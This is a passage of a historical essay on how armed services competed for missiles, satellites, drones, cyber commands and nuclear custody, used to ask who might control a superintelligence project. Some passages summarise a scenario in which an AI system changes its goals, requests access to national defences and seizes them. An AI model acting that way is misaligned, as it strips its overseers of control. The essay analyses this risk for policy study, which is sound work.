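The Army sought shorter-range missiles more wholeheartedly. On 1 November 1955 Wilber Brucker, the Army's civilian secretary, argued before the National Security Council that the Army needed an intermediate-range missile. According to *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System*, the Joint Chiefs told Wilson the next day that the need was urgent, but they could not agree on which service should have the missile. Wilson therefore approved two, the Army's Jupiter and the Air Force's Thor. A pro-Air Force article in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that he had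 expected a genuine technical competition between them.

A year later, Wilson decided that the Air Force would fire all land-based intermediate-range missiles and the Navy all ship-based ones. Albertson's *1956* reprints much of his memorandum of 26 November 1956. The Army could keep missiles that reached up to about 100 miles beyond the front line. Since they would probably be stationed up to 100 miles behind it, their range was limited to about 200 miles. The Army was now building a missile, Jupiter, that it was not allowed to use. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the government kept both programmes going, and the Air Force deployed Jupiter in Italy and Turkey.

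Wilson wrote in his memo that a department's work in developing a weapon did not determine who would use it. An army laboratory could likewise build a superintelligent system and then have to hand it over. But building Jupiter gave the Army no way to fire it secretly, whereas engineers who had built an AI system might still know how to run it and might have kept a copy of the weights.

The memo was less successful with aircraft. Wilson limited the Army to planes weighing up to 5,000 pounds empty and helicopters weighing up to 20,000, and barred its aviators from giving close air support, meaning attacks on enemy troops near its own. But Army officers were already experimenting with armed helicopters, and by the Vietnam War the Army was using helicopter gunships in large numbers. A service is easier to keep away from a few huge missiles than from a weapon it can develop cheaply from equipment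 it already has. Similarly, a ruling about one superintelligence project might hold while each service went on building its own smaller models.

### Space, drones and computer networks

After the Army lost its longest-range missiles, it had a first-class rocket team without enough work. Wernher von Braun's engineers in Alabama had launched the first American satellite in January 1958. NASA opened that October and immediately asked for them. The Army refused but agreed to have them do work for NASA. Then, on 18 September 1959, McElroy gave the Air Force responsibility for military space launches, according to a U.S. Air Force history that also covers the Navy's unsuccessful appeal for a space command. The Army now had no military use for von Braun's giant Saturn rocket and little money to pay for it. Although it had the best people, it could not justify keeping them without a mission. Its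 leaders stopped resisting, and in 1960 more than 4,000 people moved to NASA.

The Air Force and the CIA competed for control of spy satellites. The Air Force already had its own satellite programme when Eisenhower approved a separate project, Corona, in February 1958. The CIA handled Corona's cameras and the Air Force its rockets. In 1960 Eisenhower took the Air Force's own satellite out of the usual chain of command and put it directly under the service's civilian secretary, because his scientific advisers did not want a military command to control the photographs. The Air Force and the CIA formed the National Reconnaissance Office in 1961, then fought over it until a new agreement in 1965 gave it a stronger director and a supervising committee. Eisenhower had a personal stake in who controlled the satellites because he relied on the photographs to judge Soviet strength. A president who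 relied on a superintelligent system for advice would have an even stronger reason not to leave it with one service.

The drone dispute looked more like a quarrel over purchasing. In March 2007 General Michael Moseley, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked to put his service in charge of developing and buying every military drone that flew above 3,500 feet. The other services objected, including the Army, which was developing a close relative of the Air Force's Predator. Deputy Defense Secretary Gordon England turned down the request in September. He told the Army and Air Force to combine their purchases and set up a task force to coordinate the rest.

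Moseley argued that duplication wasted money. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air-power think tank, similarly called for redrawing the services' roles because money spent on duplicate equipment is not available for something essential. The argument is reasonable, but a service usually finds it most convincing when it expects to keep the job itself. In April 2008 Gates complained publicly that getting the services to send more surveillance aircraft to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". The Air Force had asked to manage the larger drones at a time when Gates thought it was too slow to supply them. It had behaved similarly over long-range missiles in 1950.

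The Air Force's attempt to create a cyber command began with a civilian, its secretary Michael Wynne, who announced it in November 2006. The service planned to open the command in October 2008, set up a provisional headquarters, and ran television advertisements about defending cyberspace. But in June 2008 Defense Secretary Gates removed both Wynne and General Moseley, the Air Force chief of staff, mainly over the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons and parts. Their successors suspended the plan in August and later replaced it with a smaller unit. In 2009 Gates ordered the creation of the joint Cyber Command, whose first commander was the director of the NSA, an Army general.

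Wynne and Brucker blur the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each was a political appointee who was supposed to supervise a service but became its advocate. If a civilian service secretary asked for a superintelligence project and got it, officers would gain control of it.

### When services fought and who settled it

The Air Force won the contests over long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles and military launches, where the main question was which service should have the technology. It did not get sole control of satellites, larger drones or computer networks, because civilians chose a joint arrangement. A president could also give superintelligence to the Energy Department, a joint command or a new agency rather than a single service. One service would therefore have poor odds of winning the whole project by lawful means, although six disputes are too few to estimate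 those odds numerically.

A service can also lose its bid while the military keeps control. Cyber Command took the cyber mission away from the Air Force, but the mission stayed in the military. A president who put superintelligence under a joint command to stop the services from quarrelling would likewise keep it under military control.

Services fought hardest for a technology when someone else was about to get it. They were most likely to neglect it when it competed with the weapon their leaders had spent their careers with. Both conditions can hold at once, as they did with long-range missiles, so a service that has not invested in a technology may still fight for it once a rival appears. The dispute over custody of the atomic bomb was different because the rival was a civilian commission that already held the weapons.

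In none of the six disputes did a service try to keep the technology by force. The most defiant person was probably John Nickerson, an Army colonel who protested Wilson's memo by passing secret papers to reporters and others outside the Army. A court martial in 1957 fined him and suspended him from rank for a year. But these disputes lasted months or years, and a service that lost could expect another chance in the next budget. They also became famous because somebody objected, and historians would have less reason to write about a service that gradually gained control of something no rival wanted.

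Rivalry between the services may have helped civilians stay in charge. Huntington (1961), in *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services*, questioned the usual view that such competition weakens central control. When the services disagree, each has a reason to expose the others' weak arguments, and civilians can choose among them. But Michael Hobkirk, a retired British Ministry of Defence official, argued that rivalry hinders coherent defence planning, and proposed a powerful central staff as part of the remedy.

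Hobkirk's remedy, a central staff strong enough to stop the services from competing, might well save money on tanks and aircraft. It would be riskier for superintelligence, because that staff could also bid for control of the project on behalf of all the services. The president would then hear one military recommendation, and no general would have much reason to argue against it.

### What officers and military scholars now write

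People who teach and advise the American military have begun to write about superintelligence, but the best-known recent articles do not propose that a service should run the project. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ben Zweibelson, a military theorist and retired Army officer, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing and expects it within about a decade. He wants the military profession to advise politicians, companies and universities on why the danger from superintelligence differs from that of nuclear weapons. On the scale of five degrees of control, that role is at most a seat and information.

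An officer who agreed with Zweibelson's article might go further and conclude that the military should take charge. The article argues that private industry now leads in a technology that could decide the future of civilisation, and that democracies may be too slow to rein it in. It opens with a story in which the US government seizes OpenAI's system under emergency powers in 2027. Zweibelson also expects AI to replace today's forces entirely, which is the fear of obsolescence at its most extreme.

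But Zweibelson also gives that officer a reason to hold back. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does only what its designers intended, a superintelligence could change its goals and turn on its operators, perhaps without their noticing. In his story, the American system asks for access to all the country's defences and takes control of them in May 2030. A service with custody of such a system might be the first to lose control of it.

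James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, sees a large role for officers after AI takes over the fighting. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argues that AI will run the first decisive battles because a side that pauses for human approval will lose. He thinks humans should still decide whether to start a war, but forces must be able to defend themselves without waiting for permission. Staff officers would write the "commander's intent", a statement, possibly tens of thousands of pages long, of what the system should achieve and what it must not do. They would test it in thousands of simulations and keep revising it.

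In the future Lacey describes, the military profession survives by moving from fighting to writing instructions. Halperin would probably see this as an attempt to protect the profession's essence. Lacey expects private laboratories to produce AGI and does not say who should own the military version. But officers could not write and test instructions on that scale without regular access to the system and some influence over how the engineers trained it. The military would therefore need the power to set requirements, and perhaps custody as well if the system had to keep working when a war cut its links to the company.

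Mark Beall, a former Defense Department AI official, describes two races in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. The first is with China for economic and military supremacy. The second is towards superintelligence, in which he says humanity is racing against time and its own creations. He wants the United States to dominate the first without causing a disaster in the second. A service that accepted this distinction could demand more AI for its own forces while leaving superintelligence to somebody else. In practice, the two would be hard to keep separate because the same companies and chips would serve both.

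The department's record gives some support to those who expect neglect. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's civilian head of research, thinks the department has historically used AI too little. Michael is not neutral, since he is responsible for speeding up its use, but an official in his post has little to gain by exaggerating his own department's failings.

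No service has publicly proposed taking control, but that is only weak evidence that none wants it. The Army Air Forces made its 1946 claim to missiles through internal proposals and lists of requirements. If a service wanted control of a superintelligence project today, signs of it would probably appear in a budget request or a draft security rule before they appeared in a journal article.

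## What did the American services do about the atomic bomb?

Civilian scientists handed the atomic bomb project to the US Army in 1942, three years before anyone had a working bomb, so the Army never had to seek control of it. After the war, the services first tried to keep a role in running atomic energy, then spent twenty years getting the finished weapons back from the civilian agency that Congress had put in charge.

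### How the Army got the project

The Navy took an interest first. In March 1939 Enrico Fermi told a group of naval officers about nuclear fission, and the Naval Research Laboratory soon gave $1,500 for uranium research. Ross Gunn, a physicist at the laboratory, hoped that uranium could power submarines. That autumn President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee with one officer from each service, and the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for its first experiments. The bomb programme eventually cost about $2 billion.

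In 1940 the committee came under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran much of the government's wartime research. Bush dropped the officers but gave Gunn a seat. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, lists Gunn among the committee's ten members in late 1941. By then Bush had decided that a bomb might be ready in time for the war, and that the committee lacked the organisation to make one.

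Making an atomic bomb would take enormous factories, and Bush's scientists had never built anything on that scale. In March 1942 he suggested bringing in the Army. Roosevelt had no objection, as long as Bush was sure the War Department could keep the secret. Under the plan Roosevelt approved in June, the Army would build the plants while Bush's organisation continued the research. By the middle of 1943 the Army had taken over the research contracts as well.

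Roosevelt had told Bush to leave the Navy out. The usual explanation is that the Army's engineers knew much more about large construction projects. Bush had also quarrelled over control of military research with Admiral Harold Bowen, who had directed the Naval Research Laboratory, and this is unlikely to have helped the Navy.

The Navy's laboratory continued its work without the Army. Philip Abelson, a physicist there, was separating the light form of uranium that a bomb needs by holding a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one. In 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, heard about the results, and the Army built its own plant on the Navy's design. A navy that lost a superintelligence project could similarly continue a smaller one in its own laboratories, and the main project might later need it.

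### What Groves controlled

Leslie Groves, the officer who ran the project, had not wanted the job. He had overseen the building of the Pentagon and was hoping for a posting overseas when his superiors put him in charge of the bomb project in September 1942. Within days he drafted a letter giving the project the highest priority for materials, and the head of the War Production Board signed it. Groves went on to direct construction, research, security and the hunt for the German bomb programme.

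A small Military Policy Committee supervised Groves. According to doc.surf's *Military Policy Committee*, War Secretary Henry Stimson proposed seven or nine members, but Groves wanted three because he could keep three people well informed. Bush was chairman, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate. The other members were General Wilhelm Styer and Rear Admiral William Purnell, which gave the Navy a seat. But because the committee relied on Groves for information, it was poorly placed to discover anything he chose not to report.

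Congress knew even less. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in the war effort, dropped an inquiry into one of the plants because Stimson asked him to. Truman learned the details only in April 1945, after he became president, from Stimson and Groves, two of the few people he could ask. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, estimated that each bomb would explode with the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

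Groves had less success in commanding the scientists. He wanted the staff of Los Alamos to become Army officers, and Oppenheimer was willing. But the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected, and others might have refused to come. The laboratory opened in 1943 with civilian staff under a contract with the University of California, and a plan to put them in uniform at a later date was never carried out. Because their expertise was scarce, the scientists had more bargaining power than their formal position suggested, and AI researchers probably would too.

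For a short time the officers also largely controlled the decision to use the bomb. Under an order of 25 July 1945, the air force was to drop further bombs on Japan as they became ready, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision from Truman. On 10 August, the day after that attack, Truman required his express approval for any more, though the Army still had custody of the bombs.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

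War Department lawyers drafted the first plan for peacetime control of atomic energy, the May–Johnson bill, which was introduced in October 1945. It proposed a part-time board with a full-time administrator and deputy, and serving officers could have held any of these posts. Bush and Conant supported it. Many younger scientists, tired of Groves's secrecy rules, lobbied against it, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a commission of full-time civilians. Wellerstein (2012, *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*) thinks May–Johnson's critics were not entirely right to call it a military bill.

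The fullest account of the argument over who should control the bomb is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), which quotes a lawyer's summary of the case for civilian control. Some supporters feared that generals would misuse the bomb, while scientists expected arbitrary orders from officers who did not understand their work. A few worried that people with authoritarian training would not answer to the public. In favor of military control, officers could point out that the Army had just built the bomb.

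News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 and helped those who wanted more military control. Senator Arthur Vandenberg then proposed a military board that could look into almost anything the Atomic Energy Commission did. After a public outcry he settled for a committee concerned with military applications, though he still wanted no "single closed door" to the committee. On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created three bodies.

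- The Atomic Energy Commission had five civilian members and a civilian general manager. It developed, made and kept the weapons, but the head of its military division had to be an officer.
- The Military Liaison Committee represented the services. It had a right to information and could take disagreements to the service secretaries, who could take them to the president.
- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses of Congress, had its own expert staff and watched over the programme.

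The services had once commanded the project, but now they had little more than representation and access to information. But the act let the president direct the commission "from time to time" to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so he could return the bombs to them without a new law.

### The first bid for custody

The commission took over at the start of 1947. In April its chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that there were about 13 bombs, none of them assembled. The services kept a joint organisation for atomic weapons, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which Groves led until he retired in 1948. Groves suggested dividing the work with the commission by asking the president for all the weapons.

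That November General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. He had also approached the Army's chief of staff, General Dwight Eisenhower, who as president would later transfer most of the stockpile to the military. Only the Navy actively supported Brereton.

The communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 made the question of who should keep the bombs more pressing, and the two sides met in New Mexico in May. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, argued that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after. He said they needed constant inspection and testing by people who could also see how to improve the design. General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, replied that the weapons had to be under a single command in an emergency,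 and that soldiers could rely only on a bomb they had handled, assembled and repaired themselves.

Both arguments were reasonable, and each side favored the one that would give it the bombs. Donald Carpenter, a former arms company executive and the liaison committee's first civilian chairman, proposed as a compromise that the military keep the weapons and let the scientists study them. Lilienthal refused. Then, on 24 June, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but their atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

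On 21 July James Forrestal, the first secretary of defence, formally asked Truman for custody of the stockpile, with the backing of all three services. Truman refused. He publicly called custody a "proper function of the civil authorities", and wrote to Forrestal that it was closely tied to weapons research and that the existing system worked. In private, according to Forrestal's diary, he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. Forrestal thought the president might reconsider after the November election.

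In the meantime the services learned to do the commission's job. By 1950, one storage site, code-named Baker, had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel, including two bomb assembly teams of 77 people each. Soldiers did the inspection and routine maintenance under the commission's supervision. The commission had too few staff to run the site without them and had no plan to hire more. The services could almost certainly have run it for a week without civilian help.

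### How custody moved

The first transfers were possible because the core of nuclear material was in a removable capsule, and the rest of the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. The president could therefore let the military have the incomplete bombs while the commission kept the capsules. In June 1950, shortly before the Korean War, Truman gave the services 90 incomplete bombs for training.

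After the Korean War began, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to store more incomplete bombs in Britain so that only their small nuclear capsules would have to cross the Atlantic in an emergency. Robert LeBaron, the liaison committee's civilian chairman, persuaded the commissioners to support the request. Truman approved it the next day, and other incomplete bombs went to Guam and an aircraft carrier later that summer.

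In April 1951 Truman went further and gave the military a few capsules, nine by historians' count. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, heard about the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided. Truman put General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff and a nephew of Senator Arthur Vandenberg, in charge of the weapons as his personal representative. Five days after agreeing to the transfer, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur for publicly challenging his policy in Korea. He evidently did not think that letting the Air Force hold some bombs meant giving up control of his generals.

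| Date | What happened | Military share of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| January 1947 | The Army handed everything to the commission | None of about 13 bombs |
| July 1948 | Truman refused Forrestal's request | None of about 56 |
| Summer 1950 | Truman sent incomplete bombs overseas | No complete weapons |
| April 1951 | Truman transferred nine capsules | About 2 per cent |
| January 1953 | Eisenhower took office | A few dozen of about 1,000 |
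| December 1954 | Eisenhower approved storage at bases in the United States and more storage abroad | About 19 per cent authorised, with 40 per cent planned by July 1955 |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transferred the largest weapons | 82 per cent |
| January 1961 | Eisenhower left office | About 90 per cent |
| 1966 | The commission kept a reserve of 1,800 | About 94 per cent |
| March 1967 | The commission gave up the reserve | All finished weapons |

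The 2 per cent figure is nine capsules divided by the 438 weapons in the stockpile that year. The figures for 1953 and 1961 are Wellerstein's, and most of the others come from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The stockpile was also growing fast, reaching 12,305 weapons by 1959, so the commission's small remaining share that year was still more than 2,000 weapons, far more than it had held in 1948.

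The Defense Department did not get everything it asked for. In September 1952 Truman approved a rule giving it the weapons stored abroad, plus as many at home as it needed for readiness. Later that year the department wanted to ask for the whole stockpile, but dropped the idea after consulting the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. A few months later, Eisenhower learned from a National Security Council memorandum (1953) that the acting secretaries of state and defence both favoured transferring all completed weapons. In June he approved the transfer of only enough nuclear capsules to match the incomplete bombs the military already had in places under American control.

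The commission won one concession, on hydrogen bombs. In 1955 Eisenhower decided that any weapon above 600 kilotons, about forty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, would stay in the commission's custody even on a military base. The commission therefore had to station civilians at bomber bases and on ships. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, complained that a civilian on a warship, however well disguised, might tell an enemy what the ship was carrying. Within two years the commission had withdrawn its civilians and made the base commanders and ships' captains its custodians, although its custody was partly meant to guard the bombs against those same officers.

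The shares in the table also don't show what would have happened in an emergency. A practice alert in June 1955 had shown serious delays in handing over the weapons. From 1956, if any one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the commission's staff had to give the military every finished weapon without waiting for the president. A 1960 revision of this rule required an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them. Eisenhower had meanwhile given commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, so the military had gained part of the right to decide on their use as well as custody of them.

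The last transfer was close to a routine cost-saving measure. In July 1966 the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, pointed out that giving up the remaining weapons would save 36 jobs and $293,000 a year. The two sides argued for several months over the wording of a letter to President Johnson, who agreed to the transfer in February 1967. They signed the new arrangements in March.

### Why the services got the weapons

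In Wellerstein's account, the policy changed through many small decisions, and he suggests three connected causes: the growing Soviet threat, a less determined commission and changes in the weapons. The Soviet threat made speed more valuable. A delay of some hours might have been tolerable in 1948, but by the 1960s missiles stood ready with warheads attached, and they would have been useless if a civilian had to keep the capsules separate.

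Later bombs had sealed cores that were hard to remove, which made separate custody of the cores impractical. This only partly explains the transfers to the military, because engineers chose those designs. Wellerstein observes that they could have chosen others if civilian custody had been the main concern. Each transfer made it more natural to design weapons for soldiers to keep, and those weapons became a reason for the next transfer.

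The people defending civilian custody also changed. Lilienthal, who left in 1950, fought for it because he believed that a new agency's habits in its first years would determine its later power. By May 1952 Dean (1952) was offering to work out a plan to put more weapons in military custody whenever the Joint Chiefs wanted. In 1961 the White House aide Samuel Belk forwarded the commission's history of the dispute. In his covering note, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, he wrote that the commission seemed to want to keep the weapons and had chosen a "rather poor way of saying it".

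Civilians made most of the successful requests. Forrestal, Carpenter, LeBaron and Wilson were all appointees whose jobs were supposed to strengthen civilian control of the military, and each took the military's side on custody. The services also mostly agreed once their rival was a civilian commission, which fits Huntington's point that civilians can control the military more easily when the services disagree. The Joint Chiefs were not always eager, however, and in 1951 they rejected as "untimely" a proposal to give them more capsules.

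Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* describes the arrangement of 1946 as assertive control, in which civilians take a direct part in nuclear operations. Under delegative control, the alternative, civilians set policy and leave operations to officers. By that standard, civilian control became delegative rather than ending in 1967, and the president could still forbid the use of any weapon. Kennedy's administration had taken back some control with tighter orders and electronic locks, even as the military's share of the stockpile kept rising.

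Congress was often late to notice changes. In January 1960 NATO's commander, an American general, decided to keep complete American bombs on some allied aircraft, ready to take off within minutes. The Pentagon reasoned that the bombs remained in American custody because an American soldier was guarding them. Chet Holifield, a member of the joint committee, thought this plausible while the aircraft were on the ground but not once they had taken off. A subcommittee toured Europe that December and then complained that the Pentagon should have told Congress about the new procedures before they took effect in July.

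### How far the precedent applies

The services sought custody of the bomb lawfully and persistently, and they succeeded almost completely. Forrestal and the Joint Chiefs accepted Truman's refusal, but the Chiefs raised the subject again in 1951. They risked very little by asking again, and a transfer was hard to undo. The closest thing to a reversal came when Eisenhower agreed to transfer the largest bombs and then decided to keep them with the commission, a decision that lasted less than four years. A president who refused to give an armed service control of a superintelligence project should therefore expect more requests, probably after each foreign crisis.

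The handover of January 1947 is the best evidence from this case that the armed forces would not unlawfully seize a superintelligence project. The Army had built the bomb and had custody and command of it, and it gave these up because a law required it to. But it was surrendering about 13 unassembled bombs when no other country had any. An officer told to hand over a system that might soon decide the outcome of every future war would have more reason to hesitate.

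The events of 1942 are a poor guide to whether a service would try to take control, because the Army was invited to take over the bomb project. Nobody knew then whether a bomb would work, and the scientists needed somebody to build the factories. AI companies already have data centres and AI systems, so a government project would probably begin with something a service could already see was valuable.

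The services also never got control of the laboratories that designed the bombs or the factories that made them. These stayed with the commission, and the Energy Department now has them. A similar division for superintelligence would give the services working copies of the system and leave the research to civilians. That division was stable for bombs because an air force with 10,000 of them still had to go to the commission for a better one. But an air force with a working copy of a system past the critical point, and enough chips to run it, might be able to make a better system itself.

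## What did armed forces do in other countries' nuclear programmes?

The American services asked civilians for the bomb and accepted the answer, though they later asked again. Armed forces in some other nuclear countries had more options, because those countries went through coups, purges or long periods of military rule. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects essays on four of them: the Soviet Union, France, China and Pakistan. Brazil and India are also useful comparisons, because Brazil's services each ran a secret nuclear project and Indian politicians kept their officers away from the bomb for decades.

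### The Soviet Union

In August 1945 Joseph Stalin put the Soviet atomic project under a Special Committee led by Lavrentii Beria, the head of the security police. The committee answered only to Stalin, as head of government, and could give orders to any ministry, according to Artemov (2020), in *Components of the Success of the Soviet Atomic Project*. In 1948 it took over a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk as the site for another uranium plant. The ministry building the factory had already spent 60 million roubles on it, and nobody told its leaders about the takeover in advance.

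The soldiers who tested, stored and prepared the Soviet bombs belonged to the executive arm of Beria's committee, not to the army, and security officers who reported directly to Beria watched the main sites. Nikolai Bulganin, a politician who also served as defence minister, sat on the committee for a time, but Artemov writes that even he did not know many of the details. The General Staff had only a special department, set up in September 1947 to help with tests, study the effects of the weapons and train troops. An intelligence agency in charge of a superintelligence project could likewise employ its own soldiers, and then it would not need an army's protection.

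Stalin died in March 1953. On 26 June, a group of senior officers waited in a Kremlin side room until Georgii Malenkov, the new premier, signalled for them, then walked into a meeting of the country's leaders and arrested Beria. Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* uses newer archival evidence to reconstruct the plot. Politicians organised it, chiefly Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev, and they needed the army because Beria controlled the police who guarded them. Marshal Georgii Zhukov led the arrest after another marshal had refused to do it. Zhukov later said that some of the leaders in the room seemed to think he was carrying out a military coup.

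The political scientist Brian Taylor argued that the officers had every reason to regard the order as legitimate. Torigian disagrees, because the plotters broke several party rules, including the one that entitled Beria to defend himself before the Central Committee. Taylor still seems right about how the order looked to the officers, who had the premier's assurance and no easy way to check the party constitution. Officers who took over a superintelligence project at a premier's request could be in the same position.

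Beria's control of the bomb was one reason for his arrest, though probably not the main one, because his colleagues were more afraid of his police and his secret files on them. The historian David Holloway found some anxiety that Beria might use an atomic bomb, or threaten to, in a coup. Malenkov also accused him of ordering preparations for the first hydrogen bomb test without telling anyone. Having just arrested Beria, his colleagues had good reason to exaggerate, and Torigian found no reliable evidence that he was planning a coup. But the complaint about secrecy has better support. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was shocked to learn that Malenkov had known nothing about the work on the hydrogen bomb, even though Malenkov had once sat on the Special Committee.

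On the day of Beria's arrest, the government dissolved the Special Committee and gave its work to a new civilian body with a deliberately dull name, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, rather than rewarding the army with the project. Vasilii Makhnev, one of Beria's closest associates on the project, said that military commanders should now be much more involved in atomic matters and that Beria had done everything he could to keep them away. Even so, the ministry kept control of the central warhead depots for about five more years. Verkhovtsev (2011), in *Ensuring the Security of Nuclear Weapons*, dates their transfer to the Defence Ministry to the start of 1958 in one place and to August 1958 in another, both more than eight years after the first Soviet bomb test.

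Soviet officers unlawfully took nuclear controls in 1991, long after the Soviet bomb project was finished. That August the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, joined a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev. The plotters took Gorbachev's "Cheget", a briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. According to one account cited by Sokolski and Tertrais, they held all three such briefcases at some point. The chiefs of the three services with strategic nuclear weapons refused to go along with the coup and cut the plotters off from the command system. Yazov was a soldier as well as a minister, so this was largely a dispute between officers.

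### France

France's civilian Atomic Energy Commission designed the country's bombs, and a joint military command ran the test site near Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. General Jean Thiry of the air force, who was in charge of the tests, reported to the commission and the defence ministry in Paris. But the site came under the army's Sahara command for local defence, and its supplies came from Algiers. France exploded its first bomb at the site in February 1960. In April 1961 the staff were preparing a fourth test, planned for 1 May.

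On the night of 21 April, four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. By morning, about 25,000 troops supported them. Thiry then received two contradictory orders, according to Tertrais's chapter on the revolt, which draws on witnesses' recollections and records from the commission. Paris told him to explode the bomb as soon as possible from 24 April. Maurice Challe, who led the revolt and was also an air force general, telephoned and asked him not to. The physicist Yves Rocard recalled Challe saying, "keep it for us, it will always be useful".

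Thiry seems to have hesitated for about a day. The head of the Sahara command had joined the revolt, and his headquarters ordered the site to obey Challe. More than 400 soldiers had come to Reggan for an exercise, and some openly sympathised with the rebels. The site's commander kept the tank crews out in the desert sun, on the pretext of training, to keep them from causing trouble. The wind forecast for 24 April was also poor, though Thiry may have used it only as an excuse to wait.

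On the evening before the test, an engineer drove the bomb's core to the test tower in his own small Citroën, while an empty convoy set out for the tower under heavy guard. The bomb exploded at 6.05 a.m. on 25 April in blowing sand. Thiry would normally have postponed the test in such conditions. The yield was about 1 kiloton, although the designers had expected 6 to 18. Nobody at Reggan knew that the generals in Algiers had given up about four hours before the explosion.

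Writers have argued ever since about whether the rebels meant to take the bomb. Donald Brennan in 1968 and Leonard Spector in 1987 wrote that France exploded it to keep it out of rebel hands, which became the usual story. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, repeated the story until conversations with French officials persuaded him that it had never happened. He seems to have softened that view later. When he published a book on the episode, RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) said the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device".

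Tertrais's account falls between the two versions and is the most convincing. De Gaulle did bring the test forward, but mainly to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge. If he had feared losing the bomb, he could have had it destroyed at once, and he would hardly have let the planned exercise take place beside it. The people at Reggan were more worried. The head of the technical team thought the rebels might use the bomb to bargain with Paris, and this fear helped persuade Thiry to go ahead with the test.

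There is no evidence that the rebels planned their revolt around the bomb. Two of the four generals had opposed the nuclear programme, partly because it competed with the war in Algeria for money and attention. Capturing Reggan by force would have meant flying perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 soldiers about 1,000 miles south when the rebels needed them in the coastal cities. Even then, they would have had only a test device, which needed automatic equipment in a tower 50 kilometres from the stores to work. Sokolski claims in the book's preface that the French government would probably have collapsed if the rebels had seized the device. Tertrais leaves open whether seizing it would have made any difference.

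Challe's telephone call was still an officer's unlawful attempt to take control of a nuclear device, and it probably took only a few minutes. Officers who rebelled for reasons unrelated to AI could make a similar call to the head of a superintelligence project. They might also gain more than Challe would have, because a trained model and its data centre would already work. The divided chain of command at Reggan made things worse, because for a weekend both sides could claim to be giving Thiry valid orders.

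### China

China's armed forces were part of its nuclear programme from early on. Nie Rongzhen, one of the army's most senior commanders, led the programme under the supervision of Premier Zhou Enlai and the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb 32 months later, according to NTI's *China Nuclear Overview*. Between those tests, Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, in which young radicals called Red Guards attacked officials throughout the country.

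Mark Stokes, who wrote the book's chapter on China, describes a programme close to breaking apart. Engineers at the main weapons factory, in Qinghai province, split into rival factions in September 1966. The next month the new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Stokes says some people saw this as an unauthorised test. In January 1967 radicals from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew, tried to occupy nuclear sites until Nie had them stopped. In February Wang Enmao, the army commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nur test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

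*Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki 2015) shows that Stokes's account of the missile test is wrong. Zhou chaired the meeting that approved the test on 11 March 1966, before the Cultural Revolution began, and Mao also authorised it. Stokes's only source for the claim, an article by Nie, instead describes a careful decision by the leadership. Officials were afraid that Red Guards would delay the test by commandeering the train that carried the warhead. Kulacki admits that he relies on official Chinese histories and that the archives behind them are closed, but his account is still better supported than Stokes's.

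Kulacki doesn't discuss Wang's threat to Lop Nur. That threat matters more here because Wang was a soldier, but the evidence for it is thin, and Sokolski and Tertrais's book is inconsistent about it. The introductory chapter describes an indirect threat in about December 1966, while Stokes's chapter describes a plainer one two months later. Wang was also the party's leader in Xinjiang, so he was not speaking only for the army. If the threat was real, he seems to have wanted protection from the Red Guards more than the bomb. That would make the test site something to bargain with, as the head of the technical team at Reggan had feared.

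The army gained control of the weapons factory lawfully a few weeks later. On 23 February 1967 troops in Qinghai's capital, Xining, stormed a newspaper office that Red Guards had occupied and killed 169 civilians. On 5 March, at Nie's urging, Zhou imposed martial law on the province and told the army to take over the factory. The hydrogen bomb test went ahead that June. A general who wanted control of a superintelligence project might therefore do best to wait for disorder that frightened the government, and then offer to end it.

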